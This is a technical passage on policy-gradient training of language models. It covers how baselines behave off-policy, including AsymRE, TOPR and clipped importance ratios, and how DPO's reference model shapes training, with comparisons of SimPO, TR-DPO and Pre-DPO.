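The baseline changes the objective because the scores are guaranteed to average to zero only when the policy being trained generated the responses. With data from another policy, a negative baseline pulls the trained policy toward the data and a positive one pushes it away. In one set of language-model experiments, raising the baseline from slightly below the data's average reward to exactly that average made training collapse.

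Much language-model training is off-policy to some degree. Generating text is slow, so developers take several gradient steps on one batch or generate text with a copy of the model that is some steps out of date. Han and Hu point out that the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can also assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters.

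### The term that no longer cancels

Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the data. Averaged over its responses, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(r-b)\,s] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[r\,s] - b\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[s], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[s] = \sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The last step holds because $\mu$ does not depend on $\theta$. The baseline therefore contributes $b\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Training uses gradient ascent, so this term increases the divergence from the data when $b$ is positive and reduces it when $b$ is negative. When $\mu=\pi_\theta$, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the baseline has no effect, as in the on-policy result.

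Suppose the data contain a right answer (reward 1) and a wrong answer (reward 0) equally often, while the current policy gives the right answer with probability $p=0.8$. The scores are 0.2 and −0.8, as in the earlier two-answer example, and the expected update is

$$0.5\,(1-b)(0.2) + 0.5\,(-b)(-0.8) = 0.1 + 0.3b.$$

On-policy, the gradient would be 0.16 for every $b$, but with these data it grows with the baseline. Below $b=-1/3$ it is negative, so training makes the right answer less likely. At $b=-1$, the right answer has weight 2 and the wrong one has weight 1. The update then mostly imitates data that are wrong half the time, and $p$ falls from 0.8 to 2/3.

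The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each response's update by the ratio $w=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. The ratios here are 1.6 and 0.4, and they bring the expected update back to 0.16 at every baseline. But a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy, the ratio is about 21,000, and that one response dominates the batch's update. In practice, developers limit the ratio, apply it token by token, or leave it out.

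### What happens when the baseline reaches the data's mean reward?

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the update with no ratio at all, which they call AsymRE. They gave each possible answer its own logit. The average update to the logit of answer $y$ is then

$$\mu(y)\,(r(y)-b) \;-\; (r_\mu-b)\,\pi(y), \qquad r_\mu = \mathbb{E}_\mu[r].$$

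If $\mu=\pi$, the baseline cancels and leaves $\pi(y)(r(y)-r_\mu)$. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether $b$ is below the data's mean reward $r_\mu$.

With $b<r_\mu$, the push on an answer weakens as that answer becomes more likely, and the policy converges. With $b=r_\mu$, the second term disappears, so each logit keeps moving at its own constant speed, and the answer with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)$ ends up with all the probability. With $b>r_\mu$, the second term reinforces whatever is already likely, so the final policy depends on the starting one.

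For baselines below the mean, Arnal and colleagues found the final policy exactly:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)(r(y)-b)-\tau\big)}{r_\mu-b},$$

where the number $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers whose $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)$ does not exceed $\tau$ vanish from the policy.

In this example, three answers with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 make up 10%, 60% and 30% of the data, so the mean reward is 0.52. The formula gives the following policies at the end of training. For the last column, each finished policy generates the data for another round with the same baseline.

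| Baseline | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Expected reward | Rounds until the best answer is the most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 67% | 20% | 0.60 | 12 |
| 0 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 0.76 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0.73 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | Never |

A baseline of 0.5 is below the mean reward, but training with it still eliminates the best answer because that answer is rare in the data. In this example, any baseline below 0.4 preserves the best answer, though training takes longer to find it when the baseline is very low. Arnal and colleagues proved more generally that a round of training with a baseline below $r_\mu$ never lowers the expected reward, but that repeated rounds reach the best answer only if the baseline is also below a threshold that depends on the data.

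One simulation used 100 arms and a data policy that favoured some arms regardless of reward, which gave a mean reward of about 0.54. With a baseline just below that mean, the final policy still used many arms. With a baseline at or above it, the final policy used only one. After a single round, high baselines did well, with expected rewards of up to about 0.89 when the best arm was worth 0.999. Over 40 rounds, the ranking changed. With baselines at or above the mean, the policy got stuck after the first round, and baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to lower final rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

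### A small shift in language-model training

Because prompts differ in difficulty, Arnal and colleagues set the baseline for language models to the group mean plus a shift, $\bar r+\delta$. The critical value is then $\delta=0$ for every prompt, which is the ordinary group-mean baseline.

Arnal and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They sampled eight answers to each problem and rewarded each answer with +1 or −1. They updated the copy of the model that generated the answers only once every 250 gradient steps. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they tried eight shifts of the baseline between −0.5 and 0.3 and changed nothing else in the loss, so this sweep isolates the effect of the baseline's value unusually well.

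Raising $\delta$ toward zero from below tended to improve accuracy on the training problems and, less strongly, on the test problems. When $\delta$ was zero or higher, accuracy on both collapsed, and larger shifts made it collapse sooner. With $\delta=0$, the collapse came only at the very end of the run. All seven repeat runs at that setting collapsed, whereas training was more stable in seven runs with $\delta=-0.1$. Entropy fell faster with higher baselines, in line with the theory's prediction that the policy narrows.

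AsymRE's recommended baseline shift is about −0.1, equivalent to −0.05 if rewards range from 0 to 1. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to every answer's advantage, even in groups where every answer is wrong. These additions would average out if the answers came from the current policy, but with answers from an older policy, they make the model imitate that policy, including its mistakes. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows this by rewriting AsymRE as REINFORCE with the group mean as the baseline, plus a separate loss for imitating the older policy's responses. It rewrites a method from the Kimi models in the same way, with a squared penalty in place of the imitation loss.

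The sign of the shift is easy to get wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* writes the baseline as $\bar r-\beta$, so a positive $\beta$ lowers it. Decugis and colleagues write $\bar r+\delta$, as in the original, but give the recommended value as +0.01. That value would raise the baseline above $\bar r$, and Arnal and colleagues' runs collapsed when the shift was positive.

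AsymRE with $\delta=-0.1$ also learned faster than GRPO on the same stale data and reached higher accuracy, although Arnal and colleagues say firm conclusions would require more tests. A later comparison had mixed results. In one off-policy setting, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an average of 48.4 for AsymRE and 46.4 for GRPO over seven maths benchmarks. AsymRE was well ahead on MATH-500 (79.2 against 70.2) and GSM8K (85.8 against 80.4), but behind on all three sets of AMC and AIME problems, including by 4.3 points on AIME 2025. The comparison used only one value for AsymRE's shift parameter, and another might have changed the ranking.

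### Can training use wrong answers without a low baseline?

Lowering the baseline stabilises training by giving wrong answers less weight. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) object in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that this discards what the model could learn from wrong answers.

The argument starts from the unweighted update with rewards of +1 and −1. Its objective includes $-\log\pi_\theta(y)$ for every wrong answer, which has no upper limit because the probability can keep shrinking toward zero. On-policy, this stops being a problem as a wrong answer becomes unlikely, because the policy then rarely samples it. A fixed dataset still contains that answer, so the update keeps lowering its probability. A baseline can guarantee a bounded objective only if it is no higher than the lowest reward, in which case wrong answers get no penalty.

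This result is compatible with Arnal and colleagues' proof that the policy converges for any baseline below the mean. The probabilities converge, but if the baseline is above the lowest reward, some logits keep growing forever. That growth is harmless when every answer has its own logit, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may harm the network's answers to other prompts.

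Le Roux and colleagues' alternative, TOPR, keeps the full weight on right answers and multiplies the weight on wrong answers by the importance ratio, capped at 1. The penalty on wrong answers therefore shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to produce them. In the two-answer example with rewards of +1 and −1, the unweighted update is 0.5 at every solve rate, while TOPR's is 0.26 at $p=0.8$ and about 0.015 at $p=0.99$.

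In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained for a single pass over answers it had generated beforehand. Unweighted REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs were degenerate. PPO soon stopped improving because clipping cancelled most of its updates. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training on only correct answers was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR.

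The REINFORCE run had no explicit baseline, which with these rewards is equivalent to a baseline of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. About two thirds of the answers in the default dataset were right, so 0.5 was below the overall mean reward. But it was above the mean for any problem that the model solved less than half the time, which may be why the run collapsed. Another possibility is that the theory for separate logits does not carry over to a shared network.

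Le Roux and colleagues then varied TOPR's baseline on two datasets, one with 10% right answers and one with 50%. They tracked the share of the total weight that falls on right answers before any tapering:

$$\frac{(1-b)\,p_\mu}{(1-b)\,p_\mu + b\,(1-p_\mu)},$$

where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of right answers in the data and the rewards are 0 and 1. Test accuracy on GSM8K peaked when this share was around 10–20%, for both datasets, and fell markedly above 50%. Using the mean reward as the baseline always gives a share of exactly 50%. On the dataset with 50% right answers, the best range corresponds to baselines of 0.8 to 0.9. On the other, where the mean reward is 0.1, it corresponds to roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

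TOPR thus works best with a baseline well above the mean reward, while AsymRE needs one below it. The likely reason is that TOPR tapers its penalty on a wrong answer as that answer becomes less likely, so it can tolerate more penalties. AsymRE applies the full penalty however unlikely the answer has become, so its baseline has to limit the penalties. But no experiment has varied the taper and the baseline together on the stale data that Arnal and colleagues used.

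Choosing which solutions to train on can have the same effect as setting a baseline, and it worked slightly but consistently better in these tests. In one scheme, Le Roux and colleagues generated 64 solutions per problem, kept the first correct one and filled the rest of the dataset with randomly chosen incorrect ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this raised accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where correct solutions were scarce.

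The full importance ratio, with no cap, performed as well as TOPR under the usual limit on gradient size, but its gradients grew as the policy moved away from the data. When 60% of the answers were wrong and the limit was much looser, training with the full ratio left the model worse than before, while TOPR still improved it.

TOPR needs the probability that $\mu$ gave to each response. *ASymPO* (2026) considers asynchronous training where the software has no record of these probabilities. Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages add up to zero, but the loss terms may not, because each advantage is multiplied by the response's average negative log-probability per token. Suppose one right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and three wrong ones have −0.25 each. If the negative log-probability is 0.5 for the right answer and 1 for each wrong one, the right answer contributes 0.375 to the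 loss and the wrong ones together contribute 0.75 in the opposite direction. *ASymPO* attributes instability to this imbalance, although the size of a loss term is only a rough guide to the size of its gradient.

### When the baseline has to equal a particular number

A stronger requirement than stability is that the update should leave the best policy unchanged once training has found it. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, call such an update *consistent* and ask which combinations of importance ratio, KL penalty and baseline can meet this requirement.

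Without a KL penalty, only the full importance ratio for the whole response works. With a penalty, there is one alternative, which needs no ratio but fixes the baseline. It uses the *penalised return*, the reward minus $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Under the best policy for the penalised objective, every response has the same penalised return:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

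The right-hand side is the *optimal soft value*. If the baseline equals it, every advantage is zero at the best policy, so the update there is zero whichever policy generated the data.

For example, let $\beta=1$, let the reference model choose a right and a wrong answer equally often, and let their rewards be 1 and 0. The best policy gives the right answer 73% of the time. Its penalised returns are $1-\log(0.73/0.5)$ for the right answer and $0-\log(0.27/0.5)$ for the wrong one, and both equal 0.62. The mean penalised return in any group of samples is therefore also 0.62, which is the required baseline. If we used the mean *raw* reward instead and 90% of the data were wrong answers, the baseline would be 0.1, every response would have an advantage of 0.52, and the update would move the best policy toward the wrong answer.

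Cao and colleagues show that subtracting this group mean is equivalent to minimising the variance of the penalised returns for each prompt. The variance is zero when all the returns are equal, which is the condition for the best policy. The baseline helps define the objective here, whereas on-policy it only affects the noise in the gradient estimate.

The argument assumes that a response fully determines what happens. This holds when a model writes an answer, but not when an agent uses tools or websites that behave unpredictably. GRPO also differs from the analysed update in its ratio, its division by the standard deviation and its separate KL penalty, so the result applies to a variant of GRPO, not the standard algorithm.

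They also reinterpret AsymRE's shift. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ times the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the data. Under some technical conditions, training with this extra term is equivalent to choosing the policy that does best under the most unfavourable reward model that still fits the data. Researchers who train policies from fixed datasets call this *pessimism*. It prevents a policy from favouring actions whose rewards are overestimated because the data are too sparse to correct the error.

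The shift lets Cao and colleagues guarantee that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Without it, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the training could consider. In the theorem, the shift is $\delta=(m-1)/(2m\sqrt n)$ for $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each, or about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts and eight responses. The bound ignores constant factors, so the formula doesn't give a recommended setting, but it suggests that the shift should shrink as the dataset grows.

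This theory does not directly explain Arnal and colleagues' language-model results. Their experiments had no KL penalty, and without one the group-mean baseline is not consistent in Cao and colleagues' sense. The main analysis is also purely theoretical, so no training runs test how large a shift helps in practice.

### Clipped ratios and shifted rewards

Between the full importance ratio and no ratio at all are the limited ratios that most software uses. Han and Hu analysed these in October 2026. Limiting the ratio makes its average less noisy, but it also means that the weighted scores no longer average to zero. The baseline then matters again, to a degree that depends on the limit. In the two-answer example with half-and-half data and $p=0.8$:

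| Weight on each answer | Expected update | $b=0$ | $b=0.5$ | $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1+0.3b$ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Ratio clipped to 0.8–1.2 | $0.12+0.2b$ | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Ratio capped at 1 | $0.1+0.06b$ | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Full ratio | $0.16$ | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With a limited ratio and a fixed baseline, adding a constant to every reward therefore changes the average update, even though it changes nothing about which answers are better. Han and Hu restore the invariance by aiming for a *covariance*. If $f(w)$ is the limited ratio, the target is

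$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\big(r,\ f(w)\,s\big) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[r\,f(w)\,s] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(w)\,s].$$

Adding a constant to $r$ does not change the covariance. With the cap at 1, the covariance is 0.13 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. This still differs from the true gradient of 0.16 because the bias from the cap remains.

When the ratio applies to the whole response, RLOO estimates this covariance without bias, and subtracting the group mean does so up to a factor of $(G-1)/G$. Invariance does not guarantee stability, though. Without a ratio, Arnal and colleagues' runs collapsed when the baseline was the group mean.

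Most implementations apply the ratio to each token separately. The group mean is then not enough, because the average weighted score varies between partial responses and some partial responses lead to higher rewards than others.

Suppose a response has two tokens, the first alone decides whether the answer is right, and half the answers are right. The average update to the second token should be zero because that token is irrelevant. Now suppose the policy chooses between two options for the second token with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the data contain them equally often, and the ratio is capped at 1. The average weighted score is then −0.06, as in the table's third row. After a good first token, the advantage is +0.5 and the update pulls the second token's probabilities toward the data. After a bad first token, the advantage is −0.5 and the update pushes them away. These errors do not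 cancel if the model treats the two cases separately.

The remedy is *score centring*, which Han and Hu credit to Marek and Ryabinin. It subtracts the average weighted score at each position before multiplying by the advantage. This average can be computed for a single token because it is a sum over the vocabulary, whereas for whole responses it would be a sum over every possible text. Once the scores are centred, any constant baseline gives the correct average again and affects only the variance. The method works even with one response per prompt, but a poor baseline can still make the estimate much noisier than RLOO's.

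## What does the reference model do inside DPO's loss?

The reference model controls how strongly DPO pushes on each preference pair and when that push fades, but not which response DPO favours. It also affects where training ends, because any change in the reference margin changes the ideal policy margin by the same amount. Experiments without a reference model have had mixed results, partly because a loss without one needs another way to handle response length. Changing the reference model has helped in several studies, although a stronger model is not always a better reference.

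### How the reference margin enters the gradient

Let $u=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so that the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))=-\sigma(-u)$. Only $\Delta_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta.$$

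The reference margin affects only the sigmoid weight, so it changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. It can still change the direction of a batch's update, because that update is a weighted sum over pairs.

Developers usually start the policy as a copy of the reference model, so $\Delta_\theta=\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and every pair begins with a weight of 1/2. Without the reference margin, the starting weights would differ widely, as the table shows for $\beta=1$.

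| Reference margin | Policy margin | Weight with the reference | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 (start) | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| −3 | +1 | 0.018 | 0.269 |
| +3 | +3 (start) | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| +3 | +1 | 0.881 | 0.269 |

In the second row, the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. But the reference model gave it 20 times the probability, so DPO treats the pair as largely learned and cuts its weight to 0.119. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this *premature satisfaction*. The last row shows the opposite effect. The policy still favors the preferred response, but by less than the reference model did, so DPO weights the pair heavily to restore the difference.

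The fading is useful. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the sigmoid weight and found that it could make the model degenerate and produce broken text.

### Where training would end

Suppose many people compare the same two responses, and the first has a reward higher by $d$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a fraction $\sigma(d)$ of them prefer it. Averaging the gradient over their labels gives

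$$-\beta\,\big[\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-u)-\sigma(-d)\,\sigma(u)\big]\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta = -\beta\,\big[\sigma(d)-\sigma(u)\big]\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta.$$

This is zero when $u=d$, so the optimal margin is

$$\Delta_\theta^* = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{d}{\beta}.$$

If 73% of people prefer the first response, $d$ is 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy's margin is then 10 above the reference margin. If the reference margin is 0, the target is +10. If it is −30, the target is −20, and the optimal policy still gives the less popular response a far higher probability. The reference margin therefore changes which policy is optimal, whereas an on-policy baseline does not.

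Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows and has no finite optimum. The reference margin determines how soon the gradient becomes small, while shared parameters and the length of training limit how large the margin gets.

The *partition function*, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, behaves more like a baseline. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the optimal soft value from the previous section, which an off-policy update on single responses needed as its baseline. Both responses share this term, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards and DPO doesn't have to compute it. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy's log-ratios to the reference model are 0.38 and −0.62, and the shared term is 0.62. Adding it to both log-ratios recovers the rewards, but the difference is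 1 with or without it. The reference margin doesn't cancel because the reference model generally gives the two responses different probabilities.

### The reference margin also corrects for length

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses usually have lower totals. If each token contributes about −1, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of about −50. A loss without a reference model would give that pair nearly full weight, and almost no weight to a pair whose preferred response is 50 tokens shorter. The model would therefore learn mostly from pairs in which the longer response was preferred. DPO uses the reference model to subtract the starting margin, so both pairs have equal weight at first.

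Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, measured what remains of this length effect after training. They computed the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token. It was 0.82 for a loss with neither a reference model nor a length correction, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for their own method, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which divides each log-probability by the response's length $|y|$:

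$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

SimPO uses a constant $\gamma$ where DPO uses $\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so its reference point is the same for every pair and doesn't require a reference model.

Meng and colleagues removed each change separately. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrected for answer length. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. "Base" means a pretrained model that the researchers fine-tuned on chat data, and "Instruct" means a released chat model.

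| Loss | Reference point | Divides by length | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reference margin | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | Constant $\gamma$ | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with $\gamma=0$ | Zero | Yes | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length division | Constant $\gamma$ | No | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Replacing the reference margin with a constant $\gamma$ made the model worse than DPO unless the loss also divided by length. The choice of $\gamma$ changed results by 4.7 points on the base model, where 1.6 was best, and by 1.2 points on the Instruct model, where 0.3 was best.

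ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) also omits the reference model, but it divides by length, compares odds instead of probabilities, and adds a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response as well. In Meng and colleagues' tests, it scored below DPO in all four settings, by 0.4 to 11.8 points. This comparison can't show which of the changes is responsible for the lower scores.

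### Removing only the reference margin

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a cleaner test by deleting $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ from DPO's loss, keeping everything else and searching for the best $\beta$ again. They also replaced the reference model's probability for each response with the starting model's probability of the same text *without* the prompt. All runs started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4.

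| Loss | Best $\beta$ | AlpacaEval 2 score | Preferred response ranked higher | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference margin | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

Training without the reference margin still improved the starting model a lot, but achieved only about 60% of DPO's gain. The resulting model ranked more held-out pairs correctly than the DPO model did, but its answers were worse and twice as long. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing the answers themselves.

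Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to maximising reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, which is the same as using a reference model that gives every response equal probability. Removing the reference therefore sets the reference margin to zero, much as removing a baseline sets the baseline to zero. A uniform distribution over text is an odd reference because most possible token sequences are long and meaningless, and this may help explain the long outputs.

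At the best $\beta$ of 100, training also stops pushing on a pair once the preferred response is barely ahead, because a policy margin of only +0.1 cuts the sigmoid weight to 0.00005. At DPO's best $\beta$ of 0.01, the weight falls gradually over hundreds of units of margin.

Tuning $\beta$ can reverse the ranking of methods. Liu and colleagues point out that ORPO, which scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, had beaten Zephyr, a well-known DPO model trained with $\beta=0.1$ that scored 13.42. DPO with $\beta=0.01$ beat both, but at $\beta=0.005$ its score fell to 12.36 and a second model, Tulu 2, degenerated. Unlike removing the reference model, lowering $\beta$ keeps every weight close to 1/2 for longer, which approaches the unweighted loss that Rafailov and colleagues found unstable.

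### Later comparisons of SimPO and DPO

Two later studies reran both methods. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and tuned $\beta$ over a wider range than Meng and colleagues had. Yuan and colleagues (2026) used the original models. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, and the 2024 rows are Meng and colleagues' results.

| Starting model | Year of test | DPO | SimPO |
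|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 2024 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B Base | 2026 | 22.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 2024 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 2026 | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Base | 2025 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 2025 | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 2024 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 2026 | 35.1 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 2024 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
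| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 2026 | 40.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 2025 | 36.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 2025 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

SimPO has kept its lead on base models. But DPO's score on the Mistral base model rose by 7.5 points between 2024 and 2026, more than SimPO's lead in either year, so scores are comparable only within the same study.

On the Instruct models, Pan and colleagues found DPO slightly ahead, and they suggest that length is the reason. For those models they sampled both responses in each pair from the model itself, so the two were closer in length than in the original UltraFeedback data. The average difference was 22–30% of the longer response instead of 47%, which left less for dividing by length to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because Meng and colleagues also sampled pairs from their Instruct models, and SimPO did better there.

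### Using a different model as the reference

If the policy does not start as a copy of the reference model, the weights at the first step are not all 1/2. They are larger on pairs where the reference margin exceeds the policy's margin, so training begins by pulling the policy toward the reference model's ranking.

Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references. On their own, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.40. The table gives the best result over several values of $\beta$.

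| Policy | Before training | Own starting model as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The Mistral policy did worse with the much stronger Llama model as its reference than with its own starting point. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference needs to be similar to the policy, since each policy did best with a reference from its own family (Tulu 2 builds on Llama 2). Two policies are too few to establish this, and the Llama reference improved Tulu 2 by less than one point.

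With the best-matched references, the best $\beta$ rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1. This may be because the term $d/\beta$ in the formula for the optimal margin is small at $\beta=1$, so the target is close to the reference model's own margin. Training then partly imitates the reference model, which is useful only if that model is good. The Mistral policy ended at 20.25, just below its reference model's 20.55.

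*sDPO* (2024) points to the same conclusion. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter reference model already trained on preferences gave better results than a stronger 70-billion-parameter model. Its policies were also 7-billion-parameter Mistral models.

A distilled reference model can keep DPO from making good but rare responses likely. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and it tends to remove rare responses. If the reference model gives a good response almost no probability, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is extremely negative, and DPO's push fades long before that response becomes likely. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) therefore argue that developers should do preference training on the large model first and distil it afterwards. They describe the gradient as vanishing when the policy margin is near zero. But a policy that starts as a copy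 of the distilled model has a margin equal to $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, far below zero, so its gradient weight starts at 1/2 and shrinks as the margin rises.

In tests on small language models, preference training after distillation led to substantially lower rewards than preference training before it. The order of the two steps changed both the reference model and the policy's starting point, so the tests don't isolate the reference model's effect.

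### Updating the reference model during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) introduces Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), which updates the reference model during training. The soft update moves the reference model's parameters part of the way toward the policy's after every step. The hard update copies the policy into the reference model every $\tau$ steps. Both versions detach the reference model, so no gradient flows through it.

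A hard update resets $u$ to zero and every weight to 1/2, including the weights of pairs on which DPO had almost stopped training. If each round reached its optimum, $N$ rounds would give a margin of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}+Nd/\beta$, where $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the original reference model. Ordinary DPO with $\beta/N$ in place of $\beta$ has the same optimum, so in theory updating the reference model weakens the pull toward the original one, just as lowering $\beta$ does.

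Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ was not enough to match TR-DPO. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts. At low KL divergence from the starting model, DPO and TR-DPO got similar ratings. At higher divergence, DPO's ratings fell sooner and TR-DPO's reached a higher peak. They attribute this to DPO often lowering the probability of *both* responses in a pair, which moves probability to text outside the dataset. The loss becomes flat as $u$ grows, and they suggest that this makes the decline hard to reverse. In a toy problem, resetting the reference model did reduce the probability of sequences outside the data, but the explanation remains a hypothesis for language models.

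On dialogue and summarisation, TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of 12 direct comparisons with DPO, which covered three model sizes and used one fixed setting for each kind of update. On AlpacaEval 2, the reported score rose from 18.2 to 27.7 for Llama-3-8B Base with hard updates, and from 40.3 to 42.8 for the Instruct model. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues' paper. When Yuan and colleagues trained both methods themselves, TR-DPO gained 7.5 points on the base model and 5.8 on the Instruct model. On the two Mistral models it gained only 2.3 and 1.4, less than SimPO did.

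### Training twice from the same starting point

Pre-DPO also uses a trained policy as the reference model. Pan and colleagues train a model with DPO or SimPO, then use it as the reference while running DPO on the same data, starting again from the original model.

This changes the weights from the first step onward. Suppose the first run raised one pair's margin by 40 and lowered another's by 20. With $\beta=0.05$, their starting weights in the second run are 0.88 and 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned and less to pairs that conflicted with the rest of the data.

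The length-controlled score rose in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.0 points. To check whether extra training explained the increase, Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two passes over the data.

| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO, one pass | DPO, two passes | Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Instruct | 36.3 | 35.2 | 39.3 |

The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation. In theory, if the first run uses $\beta_1$ and the second uses $\beta_2$, the final optimum is the same as for one DPO run with $1/\beta=1/\beta_1+1/\beta_2$. On the base model above, the values were 0.005 and 0.05, which are equivalent to a single $\beta$ of about 0.0045. Ordinary DPO did best at 0.005, so the two optima are almost identical. If the theory is a fair guide here, Pre-DPO's gain comes from the order and strength of the updates during a single pass, not from a different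 optimum.

It was less clear whether the source of the reference model mattered. Pan and colleagues split the data in half and trained a reference model on each half. For a policy trained on the first half, the reference model from the same half raised the score by 2.3 points, and the one from the other half raised it by 1.3. For a policy trained on the second half, the changes were +0.2 and −0.1, which are too small to support any conclusion.

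### Ignoring the reference model when it disagrees with the label

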